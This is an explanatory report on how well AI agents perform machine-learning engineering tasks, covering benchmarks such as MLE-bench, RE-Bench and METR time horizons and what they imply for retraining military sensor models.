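# AI Agents Doing Machine-Learning Engineering End to End, and How Far the Evidence Carries Over to Military Retraining

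## What the job of a machine-learning engineer consists of

Machine-learning engineers prepare data and train, debug, tune, test, deploy and update models. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. AI agents now do a growing share of it, and companies including Meta use them on models in daily service. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools for tasks such as running code and editing files.

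Armed forces could use AI agents that can do machine-learning engineering, because the models that find vehicles, ships or mines in their sensor data become less accurate when the season, the terrain or the opponent's equipment changes. Someone then has to retrain the models, often with few labelled examples and against an opponent who is trying to defeat them. Whether agents could take over this work depends on which tasks it involves.

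### How a model learns, and how engineers check it

To build a model that finds vehicles in drone pictures, for example, engineers start with labelled examples, which are pictures in which a person has drawn a box around every vehicle and written down its type. The model is a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs each picture through the formula, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the boxes the model predicts line up with the vehicles.

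Finding the vehicles in the training pictures proves little, because the model may have memorised them. Google's *Datasets*, a page from a beginners' course, therefore recommends testing on different examples. Engineers usually split the data into three parts. They train on most of it, use a validation set to choose between models, and use a test set to judge the final choice. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, makes the same distinction between validation data, which help to tune a system, and testing data, which provide an independent evaluation of it.

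Engineers hold back a test set as well as a validation set because choosing the version with the best validation score makes that score misleadingly high. Suppose an engineer trains forty equally good versions, and chance shifts each validation score independently, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The best of the forty will score roughly two points above its true level because the engineer picked the luckiest. The test score avoids this bias only as long as nobody uses it to choose between versions. Agents can try hundreds of versions, which gives them far more chances than people have to break this rule.

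Tuning means trying out the settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of each shift or the number of rounds, and comparing the results on the validation set. Fine-tuning means taking a model that already works and training it further on a smaller set of new examples. Most retraining is fine-tuning because it needs less data and computing time. The model can lose some of its earlier abilities in the process, so a drone model fine-tuned on snow needs a test on grass as well.

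### One retraining job from start to finish

Suppose the drone model was trained on summer pictures and winter has come. Someone first has to notice that it is failing, because the model doesn't flag its own errors. Many teams run software that compares recent inputs with reference data, often the training data. When it finds a large difference, called drift, the team investigates, retrains the model or returns to an older version, as *Update Opacity* (2026) describes. Other teams retrain on a fixed schedule. Neither method measures accuracy. Drift software may raise an alarm over harmless snow and miss a good decoy that the model misclassifies, because the decoy changes the picture very little. Measuring accuracy requires correct labels for recent pictures, which tend to arrive late. Retraining at every alarm doesn't solve the problem either, because retraining takes computing and engineering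 effort and carries operational risk, according to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026).

Next the team collects winter pictures, removes duplicates and damaged files, and labels the rest. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* and found that software already ran much of the routine work on a schedule, including retraining on fresh data. People still had to keep the labels accurate and deal with labels that arrived late.

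The engineer then trains the model and debugs the training run. Some failures stop the job, such as running out of memory, but others produce no error message. If a script attaches each label to the wrong picture, for example, training runs to the end and produces a bad model. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) treats training and recovery from failure as one of six phases in an engineer's ordinary cycle at Meta, where shared computers interrupt jobs and data feeds break. One full cycle on one model takes several weeks.

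The engineer uses the validation set to choose among a few candidate models, then tests the chosen one. Engineers normally compare it with the model now in use, according to *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the same interview study. An average score can hide poor results, so a careful tester also looks at each vehicle type and each kind of weather separately.

The best model may be too big to run on the drone. Engineers shrink a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, by deleting parameters that matter little, or by training a small model to imitate the large one. Any of these can reduce accuracy, often on rare or small objects, so engineers need to test the shrunken model separately.

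The last steps are deployment and then monitoring, which leads back to the first step. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed released a new model to a small share of users, then to larger shares, and a person authorised each stage. They also added failures from the field to the test data. The researchers had expected this late part of the work to be the easiest to automate but found it as manual as the rest. The interviews date from 2021 and 2022, before capable agents, so they describe how engineers did the work but don't show how much of it could be automated.

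### Agents, harnesses and degrees of autonomy

A language model cannot launch a training job by itself. It needs a harness, the software that supplies tools, tracks what has happened and organises the model's attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent is always a test of harness and model together. Changing the harness can change the score substantially. In *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two harnesses on a set of AI-development tasks, where a score of 1 represents the level of systems built by human engineers. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 scored 0.66 in Claude Code and 0.37 in Codex, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher in Codex.

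"End to end" here means every step from noticing a model's failure to having a working replacement in use. Researchers often mean less by it. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts a task as end-to-end if it draws on at least two stages of a model's life.

How many steps an agent covers is one matter, and how closely people supervise it is another. Three degrees of supervision are enough for most purposes:

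- Assistance: an engineer runs the job, hands pieces of it to the agent and checks each piece.
- Human on the loop: people set the goal and review the results, but do not carry out or approve each step.
- Unattended: the agent decides when to retrain, does the work and puts the new model into use. People can read the logs or switch it off.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) offers a finer scale, with five levels named after the role left to the person. An "approver" steps in when the agent fails, reaches a risky point or needs consent, while an "observer" has only activity logs and an emergency switch. In *stratum*, Phani, Strauss and Schelter (2026) call agents fully autonomous if they generate and validate a complete data-to-model program, but this definition doesn't specify who chose the goal.

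It is hard to say whether an agent has replaced the engineers when it does every step but people write the goal and sign off on the final model. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a system at Meta that comes close to this. Agents proposed, programmed, trained and evaluated changes to a model that ranks search suggestions, while engineers kept control of the objective, the direction of the agents' search, the final review and the live experiment. The loop never paused for the engineers, so this is human on the loop. But their few interventions mattered. The first version optimized a measure of clicks that rewarded easy predictions and did not track the benefit to users, and engineers diagnosed this and changed the measure. They also redirected the search after all eight attempts at one type of change had failed.

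Cases like this are good evidence about the steps the agent performed but poor evidence about choosing the goal. Evidence about the steps may be more relevant to military use, since commanders are likely to keep the final approval anyway. The system that Gao and colleagues describe as autonomous is closer to assistance, because an engineer can approve, change or stop the work between each stage and the next.

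### Why the whole is harder than the parts

Suppose a retraining job has six independent steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and no failure can be repaired. The whole job then succeeds about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). For it to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.1% of the time. These figures depend a good deal on the number of steps, which is partly a convention. The winter job above has about ten, and *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) starts from a scheme of nine.

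If the agent notices a failed step with probability *d* and retries it once, again with a 95% chance of success, the step's overall probability of success rises from 0.95 to 0.95 + 0.05 × *d* × 0.95.

| Assumption (each step succeeds 95% of the time) | Whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| Ten steps, no recovery | 60% |
| Six steps, no recovery | 74% |
| Six steps, agent notices half of the failures and repeats the step once | 85% |
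| Six steps, agent notices every failure and repeats the step once | 98.5% |

Success therefore depends almost entirely on noticing errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error or beyond rescue. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a run of 100 steps survives about 10% of the time if errors are never repaired, and about 60% of the time if each later step has a 25% chance of repairing an error.

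Failures that stop a job are easy to notice. In the main campaign that Li and colleagues report, 1,252 runs were completed and 2,798 attempts failed or needed a retry, mostly because of faults in the computing infrastructure. The system resubmitted such jobs automatically. Mistakes that don't stop the job are harder to catch. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the error. If agents rescued 30.5% of spoiled retraining jobs, the 74% would rise only to about 82%. Recovery depended on the task and on how much feedback the environment gave, and a retraining job gives almost no feedback about a wrong label, though it gives plenty about a crash.

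The assumption of independence is also doubtful and could make the 74% too high or too low, so that figure is a reference point rather than a forecast. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. But when failures cluster in a few hard jobs, the remaining jobs are free of them. The best agent that Tran and colleagues tested passed 68.7% of individual tests, with about seven tests per task. If failures were independent, it would have fully solved about 7% of tasks, but it solved 31.2%.

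Retraining also has to be done repeatedly, so an agent needs to succeed consistently. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per trial will succeed in three trials in a row only about 42% of the time.

### What the benchmarks cover, and the argument they have to support

No test so far takes an agent through the whole job. Tran and colleagues compare five earlier benchmarks stage by stage and find that none covers deployment. One of the five, MLE-bench, which is built from past Kaggle competitions, covers data, training and evaluation but not monitoring. The comparison does not include labelling or shrinking a model. Their own benchmark includes every stage they list, but only as changes to program code, so an agent may write a monitoring check but never has to monitor a live model. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey, found that fewer agents handled deployment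 and monitoring than any other stage.

In their November 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues rate twelve earlier benchmarks on how well they cover AI development. Five get a "partial" and seven, including MLE-bench and PostTrainBench, get no credit. The rating is based on six layers of building AI agents, from a language model's first training to managing a computer cluster, rather than on the steps of retraining, but it shows the same uneven coverage. Their own benchmark covers all six layers, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in Claude Code matched or beat the human-built system in every one. However, in each task the agent receives an objective and its starting materials. No task starts with a deployed model that has begun to fail, and none requires new labels from the field.

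The case for handing military retraining to agents therefore has to be put together from pieces. It needs five premises:

1. Agents can train and tune a model toward a given score.
2. They can prepare data and repair failures.
3. They can tell which result is really better.
4. They do this in working organisations without engineers.
5. Military retraining is enough like these jobs for the evidence to carry over.

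The conclusion may still hold if one premise fails. If agents train models well but judge their own results badly, people can judge the results instead, and this human-on-the-loop system still saves most of the labour. Premise 4 is only partly true if "without engineers" rules out the people at Meta who set the objective.

The fifth premise is about how closely military retraining resembles other machine-learning engineering, whereas the other four are about what agents can do, so a stronger model can make those four true next year if they are false today. The two jobs can be compared because the US military already retrains models for finding sea mines, under a programme called Project AMMO. But a better agent does not by itself produce labelled pictures of a vehicle that nobody has yet photographed.

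## Training and tuning a model toward a given score

Premise 1, that agents can train and tune a model toward a given score, is the easiest of the five to test. Someone else has chosen the data and the measure, and the agent only has to improve the score. The standard test is MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024.

### Seventy-five past competitions

Kaggle is a website where companies and researchers post a dataset and a prediction problem, and teams compete for the best score. For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 finished competitions into tasks for agents. They started from 5,673 competitions, dropped those organised by Kaggle's users, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The tasks range from recognising whales to predicting taxi fares.

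The agent receives the competition's description, labelled training data and unlabelled test data, and must submit a single file of predictions. It can use a tool to check the file's format, but the tool gives no score, so the agent must set aside some of the training data for validation to estimate how well it is doing. It may not label the test data by hand or look up other people's solutions. It usually has 24 hours on a machine with one 24 GB Nvidia A10 graphics card.

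The grading program then places the agent's score on the competition's final human leaderboard and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules. Bronze goes to the top 10% in competitions with 1,000 or more teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999, and the top 40% in those with fewer than 250, so a bronze in a small competition is a modest achievement. The main result is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent earns at least a bronze. Human entrants often had weeks or months to work, though many lacked the newer methods available to agents.

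Chan and colleagues also sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding training time. The 22 competitions labeled "low" would take under two hours, the 38 "medium" ones two to ten hours, and the 15 "high" ones more than ten.

### One task from raw files to submission

One of the low-difficulty tasks is to name the species of a leaf. The agent has roughly 890 labelled leaves, about nine from each of 99 species. Each leaf comes with a picture and 192 measurements of its margin, shape and texture. Models are scored by log loss, which penalises them for giving the true species a low probability. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, documents a run on this task step by step.

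At step 2 the agent corrected how its program encoded the species and split the data for validation. The log loss was then 0.446, about what a model would get by always giving the right species a probability of 64%. At step 4 the agent fixed the image model to cover all 99 species and removed an irrelevant step that varied the colours of the training pictures. The loss fell to 0.237.

By step 15, the agent had joined the image model to a second model that used the measurements, and the loss was 0.131. By step 29, it had added stronger distortions of the training images and a rule for stopping training early, and the loss was 0.083. At step 45, it replaced the image network with a newer design, ConvNeXt-Tiny, and the loss dropped to 0.030, equivalent to giving the correct answer a 97% probability every time.

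This last program would have beaten 77% of the human entrants with its score on the agent's own validation data. On the hidden test it beat 95% and earned a bronze medal, but that test has only about 100 leaves, so part of the difference is probably luck. The run is also a showcase that used a model trained for this kind of work, and three other models failed to win a medal on the same task. Still, it fairly represents what the work involves. None of the changes was new to science, and most of the gain came from sensible choices about what to try next once the program was running.

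### How far the scores have risen

The best agent in the 2024 paper, OpenAI's o1-preview in a harness called AIDE, had a medal rate of 16.9%. The rate rose to 34.1% when the agent had eight attempts at each competition and only the best one counted. Agents of that time used their resources badly. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored about the same with zero, one or two graphics cards, and they saw no sign that it had tried to use the second card in the logs they read.

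The table shows that first result and later entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

| Date | Harness and model | Low | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 34.3% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo, o3 | 55.0% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 31.6% |
| November 2025 | Thesis, GPT-5-Codex | 65.2% | 45.6% | 31.1% | 48.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
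| February 2026 | Disarray, several models (declared label leakage) | 90.9% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 77.8% |

Disarray's developers said that their agent used label leakage, a flaw in which the data given to an agent reveals the answers it is supposed to predict. About 61% is therefore the better figure for early 2026. The medal rate also rose on medium-difficulty tasks, from 9% to 58% in sixteen months.

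For a model that finds vehicles in drone pictures, the type of task matters as much as the difficulty. In 2024, o1-preview won medals in 17.9% of its attempts at image classification, where the model names what a picture shows. It won none in object detection, where the model also has to draw a box around each object. The leaderboard doesn't break down later scores by task type. However, the high-difficulty group includes some detection tasks, such as finding abnormalities in chest X-rays, and the best entry without declared leakage won medals in 42% of that group. This is indirect evidence that agents have improved at detection too.

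One pass through all 75 competitions takes 1,800 hours of graphics-card time, so most newer papers use a smaller set, most commonly MLE-bench Lite, which contains the 22 low-difficulty competitions. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) reported medal rates on Lite of 77.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.7% each for GPT-5.5 and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Each agent had 12 hours and a much faster graphics card, an H200. These scores are no higher than the 80.3% MLEvolve reached on the same 22 tasks in February, also in 12 hours.

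Lite has probably become too easy and too noisy to separate strong models, so this doesn't show that progress has stopped. Each of its 22 competitions is worth 4.5 points, and in three of them the best and median human scores are nearly the same, so tiny differences decide the medals in those three.

### Searching through programs

To improve a model, an agent writes a training program, runs it, reads the score, revises the program and repeats. Either the harness or the language model can decide what to try next.

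In AIDE, the harness decides. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe a tree in which every node is a complete training program and every branch is an attempt to improve on the program before it. At each step the harness applies a fixed rule:

1. If there are fewer first drafts than planned, ask the language model for a new one.
2. If a program has crashed, show the model the error and ask for a repair, up to a set number of attempts.
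3. Otherwise, take the program with the best validation score and ask for exactly one change, such as a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters).

The harness runs the new program, records its score and starts again. When time runs out, it returns the program with the best validation score. Allowing only one change at a time makes the effect of each change measurable. The model receives a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full log, which would eventually grow too long for the model to process at once.

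Automatic search is older than language models. AutoML tools have long tried combinations of settings, but only from a menu people wrote beforehand, whereas AIDE can try anything its language model can program. On 16 Kaggle competitions with data in tables, AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo beat 51% of human entrants on average, and the AutoML tool H2O beat 35%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to H2O, which had only ten minutes of search per competition. The competitions were also easier than those in MLE-bench, where Chan and colleagues found that models available when AIDE came out would beat the median human in only about 10% of tasks.

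The fixed rule helped early models. With GPT-4o, AIDE's medal rate was 8.7%, compared with 4.4% and 0.8% for two general-purpose harnesses. Agents in those harnesses tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out or it had produced 500 programs.

The alternative is to let the language model work in one long session, with a command line and direct access to the files. It decides what to try and still has access to its earlier code, trained models and results. The session's history can become very long, but current models can read a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once.

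### What an elaborate harness adds

Since AIDE, developers have built harnesses with more complicated search rules, memory systems and teams of agents. Scores have risen, but the language models have also improved, so the leaderboard can't show whether the harnesses or the models caused the rise. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), a study from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, separated the two effects by comparing harnesses with the same model, hardware and time. The researchers ran open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own servers. The agents worked on one A100 graphics card. Unless noted otherwise, the model was GLM 5.2.

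The first experiment tested the effect of direct access, with six hours per run. In the chat version, the model received a description of the task and data and had to write the whole program in one reply. If the program crashed, the harness sent back the error message. In the other version, the model could open files, run code and debug freely. Direct access had the largest effect in the study. It helped GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 greatly, and even the much smaller Gemma 4 improved.

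Next they chained such sessions for 24 hours under four search rules. The harness either continued from the latest program, continued from the best one, balanced the best programs against less explored ones, or started afresh each time and kept the best result. No rule was significantly better than another. The largest average difference between any two was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

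They then removed the search rule. Their simplest agent, Malena, works in a single 24-hour session. The harness prompts it to continue when it stops, and provides tools for registering submissions, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. Malena won significantly more medals than any of the four search rules, but its average percentile was not clearly better than those of two of them.

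Teams of agents did not help either. On 14 of the harder competitions, the results were:

| Arrangement | Medal rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.7% | 48.2–62.9% |
| One session that can delegate to subagents | 45.2% | 38.1–54.8% |
| Three independent sessions | 52.4% | 42.8–61.9% |
| Three sessions that can send each other messages | 33.3% | 23.8–40.5% |

Messaging seems to have made results worse, since its interval does not overlap with the single session's. But the three sessions shared one machine, so the experiment gives little evidence about a team in which each agent has its own machine.

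Finally, the researchers compared Malena with four published harnesses on 30 competitions, mostly of medium difficulty. The four included MLEvolve, which in early 2026 had shared first place among the entries without declared leakage. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of the competitions, and the best of the four won medals in 47.1%. No harness was significantly better than Malena with any of the strongest models. With the small Gemma 4 31B, MLEvolve was ahead on average, but the intervals overlapped. Weak models may still need a harness that specifies their next step.

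Judging by the session logs, the harness machinery seems to add so little because a strong language model already does the search that the machinery was supposed to organise. With GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, Malena built one general program, spent most of the run varying it, and combined several models toward the end. A long session costs more, at about $12 of language-model use per run against $2 for one of the rival harnesses, but this is still less than the $24 to $85 for a day on the graphics card.

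One reason for caution is that the researchers tuned their own agent and may have tuned the rival harnesses less well, though they did fix bugs in them. Another is that *Frontis-MA1* reports contrary results. Its search harness beat the general-purpose Claude Code or Codex with each of four language models on Lite, but only by 3 to 8 points, which is less than two of the 22 competitions. With GLM-5.2, the search harness won slightly more medals but beat a smaller share of human entrants on average.

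The experiments by Du and colleagues allow another check, because they ran several models both in their own harness and in a general one.

| Model | Medal rate on Lite, MLExpert's harness | Medal rate on Lite, Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% |

Changing the harness changes the result by at most one competition in either direction for the first four models, while MiniMax M3 loses three. This fits the finding by Brilliantov and colleagues fairly well. An elaborate harness adds little to a strong model, but one that suits the model badly can still lower the result a lot, as with GLM 5.3 in Codex on SINGULARITY-BENCH.

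### Small models trained for the job

An armed force may not want to send its pictures to a company's servers, in which case it would need a language model it can run itself. Small models are the easiest to run, but until recently they were poor at this work. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, has a medal rate of only about 38% on Lite.

Du and colleagues raised this to 72.7% by further training, level with Kimi K3, a model roughly 80 times larger. They did it in three stages, and tested the model after each:

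- Training on examples of general coding and tool use raised the medal rate from 37.9% to 47.0%.
- Training on recorded runs by larger models, on Kaggle and scientific tasks, raised it to 62.1%.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives rewards for good results, raised it to 72.7%.

A run in the third stage lasts hours and includes many decisions, so the model can't learn which ones mattered if the reward comes only at the end. Du and colleagues therefore gave a reward after every experiment and applied it to all the decisions made since the previous experiment. A crash caused by the model earned −1, a valid result below the medal threshold about −0.4, a bronze or silver about 1 and a gold about 2. Each valid result after the first also earned a small bonus or penalty for being better or worse than the previous valid result. Two standard methods that reward whole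 runs reached only 56.1% and 60.6%, both below the model's score after the second stage.

*Frontis-MA1* starts from the same Qwen model. Training raised its medal rate from 39.4% to 60.6% in the same search harness. An enhanced harness, which added lessons from other competitions and ran experiments in parallel, brought it to 71.2%. The agent had 12 hours of computing per task, and its training jobs could use up to 12 GB of graphics memory. The language model ran separately and needs more memory than that.

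Both teams excluded MLE-bench competitions from their training data but trained on other Kaggle competitions, so part of the gain may be specific to Kaggle. Results on scientific tasks from published papers suggest that at least some of the gain carries over beyond Kaggle. The model by Du and colleagues clearly beat the published result on five of ten such tasks, while the untrained Qwen model did so on none.

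### Training from scratch on one graphics card

In most Kaggle tasks an agent can start from a model that someone else has already trained, as in the leaf example, so it is hard to tell how much the agent knows about training. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) allowed pretrained networks in only one task, segmentation, which requires a label for every pixel of a picture. Each agent started from a simple working program and had to improve it, with one A100 card, no internet and 40 to 120 minutes per task. The paper comes from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a university of the German armed forces, though its tasks are civilian.

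Seven agents did each of the seven tasks five times, for a total of 245 runs. The table gives the best five-run average that any agent achieved.

| Task | Time | Measure | Starting program | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next character in Shakespeare | 40 min | bits per character (lower is better) | 3.438 | 2.086 (Opus 4.7) |
| Classifying small pictures into 200 classes | 120 min | accuracy | 34.3% | 69.0% (Opus 4.7) |
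| Segmenting pictures | 80 min | overlap with the correct areas | 0.660 | 0.832 (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Predicting which molecules inhibit HIV | 60 min | AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.706 | 0.778 (GPT-5.5) |
| Predicting forest type from a table | 40 min | accuracy | 80.6% | 97.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| Forecasting transformer temperatures | 40 min | squared error (lower is better) | 0.384 | 0.376 (Opus 4.7) |
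| Sorting news stories by topic | 40 min | accuracy | 79.3% | 93.2% (GPT-5.5) |

The gains look larger than they are, because most of the starting programs train for only five passes through the data and longer training alone would help. Comparing the scores with published results is more informative, although the conditions differ. The best agents did about as well or better on five of the six tasks for which Kampa and colleagues list a published figure. On the molecules task they fell well short, scoring 0.778 against 0.848. In four tasks, including both picture tasks, the final score comes from validation data that the agents could use during the run, so these scores may be somewhat too high.

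Anthropic's Opus 4.7 improved on the starting programs by an average of 30% over the seven tasks, the most of any agent. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus improved least, by 19%, and its average on segmentation was below that of the starting program. On the heaviest tasks, Qwen often launched 20 to 30 training programs in a run, and once 36, nearly all of them the same design with small changes to the settings. Opus typically launched five to eight, tried several designs and stopped when the gains became small. GPT-5.5 often trained a few different models and blended them, then ended the session with about half its time unused.

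Across the seven agents, those that launched more programs tended to score lower. This is weak evidence from so small a sample, but it fits the finding that a good model needs no elaborate search. It is encouraging for retraining under time pressure, because a capable agent may need only a handful of training runs. However, the tasks have large sets of labelled examples, and only one has fewer than 5,000.

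### Whether the models remember old answers

All 75 competitions in MLE-bench are public, and the winners of many of them have described their methods online. A language model may have read these descriptions, or even the test answers, in training. If so, it would have earned its medals by memory, which doesn't help with pictures that nobody has seen before.

Chan and colleagues tested in three ways whether GPT-4o's scores were raised by prior exposure to the competitions. They measured how familiar the model was with each competition, using the probability it gave to each word of the competition's page and its five most popular discussion posts. Its scores were no better on the more familiar competitions. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make them hard to recognise, and the model's medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. Finally, they compared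 the medal-winning programs with the top 50 public programs for each competition and found no plagiarism.

These tests are reassuring about GPT-4o, but Chan and colleagues make no guarantee about later models. They also acknowledge that a plagiarism checker can't detect a borrowed strategy. They found that agents did worse on competitions held after 2022, which could mean the agents had memorized material from older ones, but newer competitions also tend to be harder.

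A model's score is worthless if the model has memorized the test answers. But a model can also learn from thousands of Kaggle discussions that blending several models usually helps, as human engineers do. Retraining requires this kind of knowledge, which the model can use on new data.

*NatureBench* (2026), also from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua, provides a further check with 90 tasks based on papers published in Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025, in fields such as cell biology and molecular design. The agent receives the data and the measure used for scoring, but not the paper or its method, and has four hours without web search. The score is the relative difference between the agent's result and the published one. Claude Opus 4.7 did best among twelve models, matching or beating the published result in 47.8% of tasks and beating it by more than 10% in 17.8%. Its median result was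 0.7% short of the published one.

These tasks are easier than Kaggle's in one respect, because the agent can submit as often as it likes and see its score on the hidden test each time. The papers are also public, so a model may have read them. But knowing a paper seems to help less than one would expect, so memory of the papers is unlikely to explain most of the successes. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 each paper and told it to reproduce the method, it came within 5% of the published result in 30 tasks. Without the papers, it matched or beat the published result in 33.

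In an analysis of 900 runs, the most common causes of failure were a badly chosen method (45%) and too little computing for the approach (24%). Misunderstanding the task was not a major cause. Agents tended to turn each problem into a familiar kind of prediction task, whether or not that suited the problem. This habit is less of a problem for updating a vehicle detector than for research, because the detector is already a familiar kind of model and someone has already chosen a method that works.

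## Agents against human experts on longer and less tidy jobs

A Kaggle competition gives the agent clean data and a fixed measure of success. Retraining a model in the field can take an engineer much longer, and the engineer often has to decide what counts as success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied how agents perform as jobs become longer and less well specified.

### Seven tasks of eight hours each

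In November 2024 METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks that each take a human expert about eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes them. In one, the agent has to make a fine-tuning program run faster without changing what it does. In another, it receives a language model whose internal table of words is scrambled and has to restore as much of the model's performance as it can. In a third, it has to find the best size and training length for a model, using only experiments with less than a fiftieth of the computing that model would need.

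METR hired experts to spend eight hours on a task and get the best score they could. An agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of the experts who worked for seven to nine hours. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised that average.

Early agents rarely reached it. GPT-4o never did, o1 did in 7% of attempts, and OpenAI's o3, from spring 2025, did in 40%. The newest task-by-task results are in METR's March 2026 analysis of its own method. That analysis compares two Anthropic models released about ten weeks apart.

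| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 succeeds | Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a small GPT model into a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Getting an older model to solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting the best model size from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing the scrambled model | 50% | 100% |

METR now uses only five of the seven tasks, and Opus 4.5 had already succeeded every time on the fifth. RE-Bench can therefore no longer distinguish the best agents from an average expert given a working day. The tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR considers the scores legitimate and notes that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at tasks where the goal is to raise or lower a number. Training a vehicle detector toward a given accuracy is such a task, so these results support premise 1.

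### From human working time to a time horizon

Because the RE-Bench tasks are all the same length, they can't show how success falls off as jobs get longer. METR's time horizon can. Kwa and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Skilled people do many tasks against the clock. The original 170 tasks range from picking out a shell script among four file names, which takes three seconds, to software jobs of up to 30 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, or an estimate where METR has no such times.
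2. An agent attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the length of the task. The fit gives each agent its own *h* and β.
4. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.

β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Together, *h* and β determine the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

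The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply a β of about 0.8, which gives the rest of the curve.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent may be much more reliable on some than on others. For tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results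 on the rest. Because retraining repeats similar jobs, a team could find out by trial which ones the agent does reliably, as long as conditions don't change too much from one job to the next.

The human times come from people who had never seen the task's code. On a few problems in METR's own software, people new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At those ratios, a two-hour task in METR's set would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore replaces much less than two hours of work by an engineer who knows the system.

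### Why the 80% figure matters more for unattended work

An agent that succeeds half the time can save an engineer a lot of work if the engineer can quickly see which half is good. If nobody checks, the failures go into use. Even with an 80% success rate, one replacement model in five would be a failure. In a January 2026 METR piece on the measure's limits, a METR researcher estimates that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify.

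A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the growth rate, argues that users need higher reliability when success is hard to check and failure does serious harm. The commenter considers military operations hard on both counts and software fairly easy, since people can test it and keep backups. Retraining falls in between, because a unit can keep the old model but will know to switch back only if someone notices that the new one is worse.

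The fitted curve would put GPT-5's 98% horizon at about one minute. That estimate deserves little trust because METR's task set is too small to measure such high reliability. According to the January note, measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. An agent may be able to do retraining jobs much longer than a minute unattended with 98% reliability, but time horizons can't establish this.

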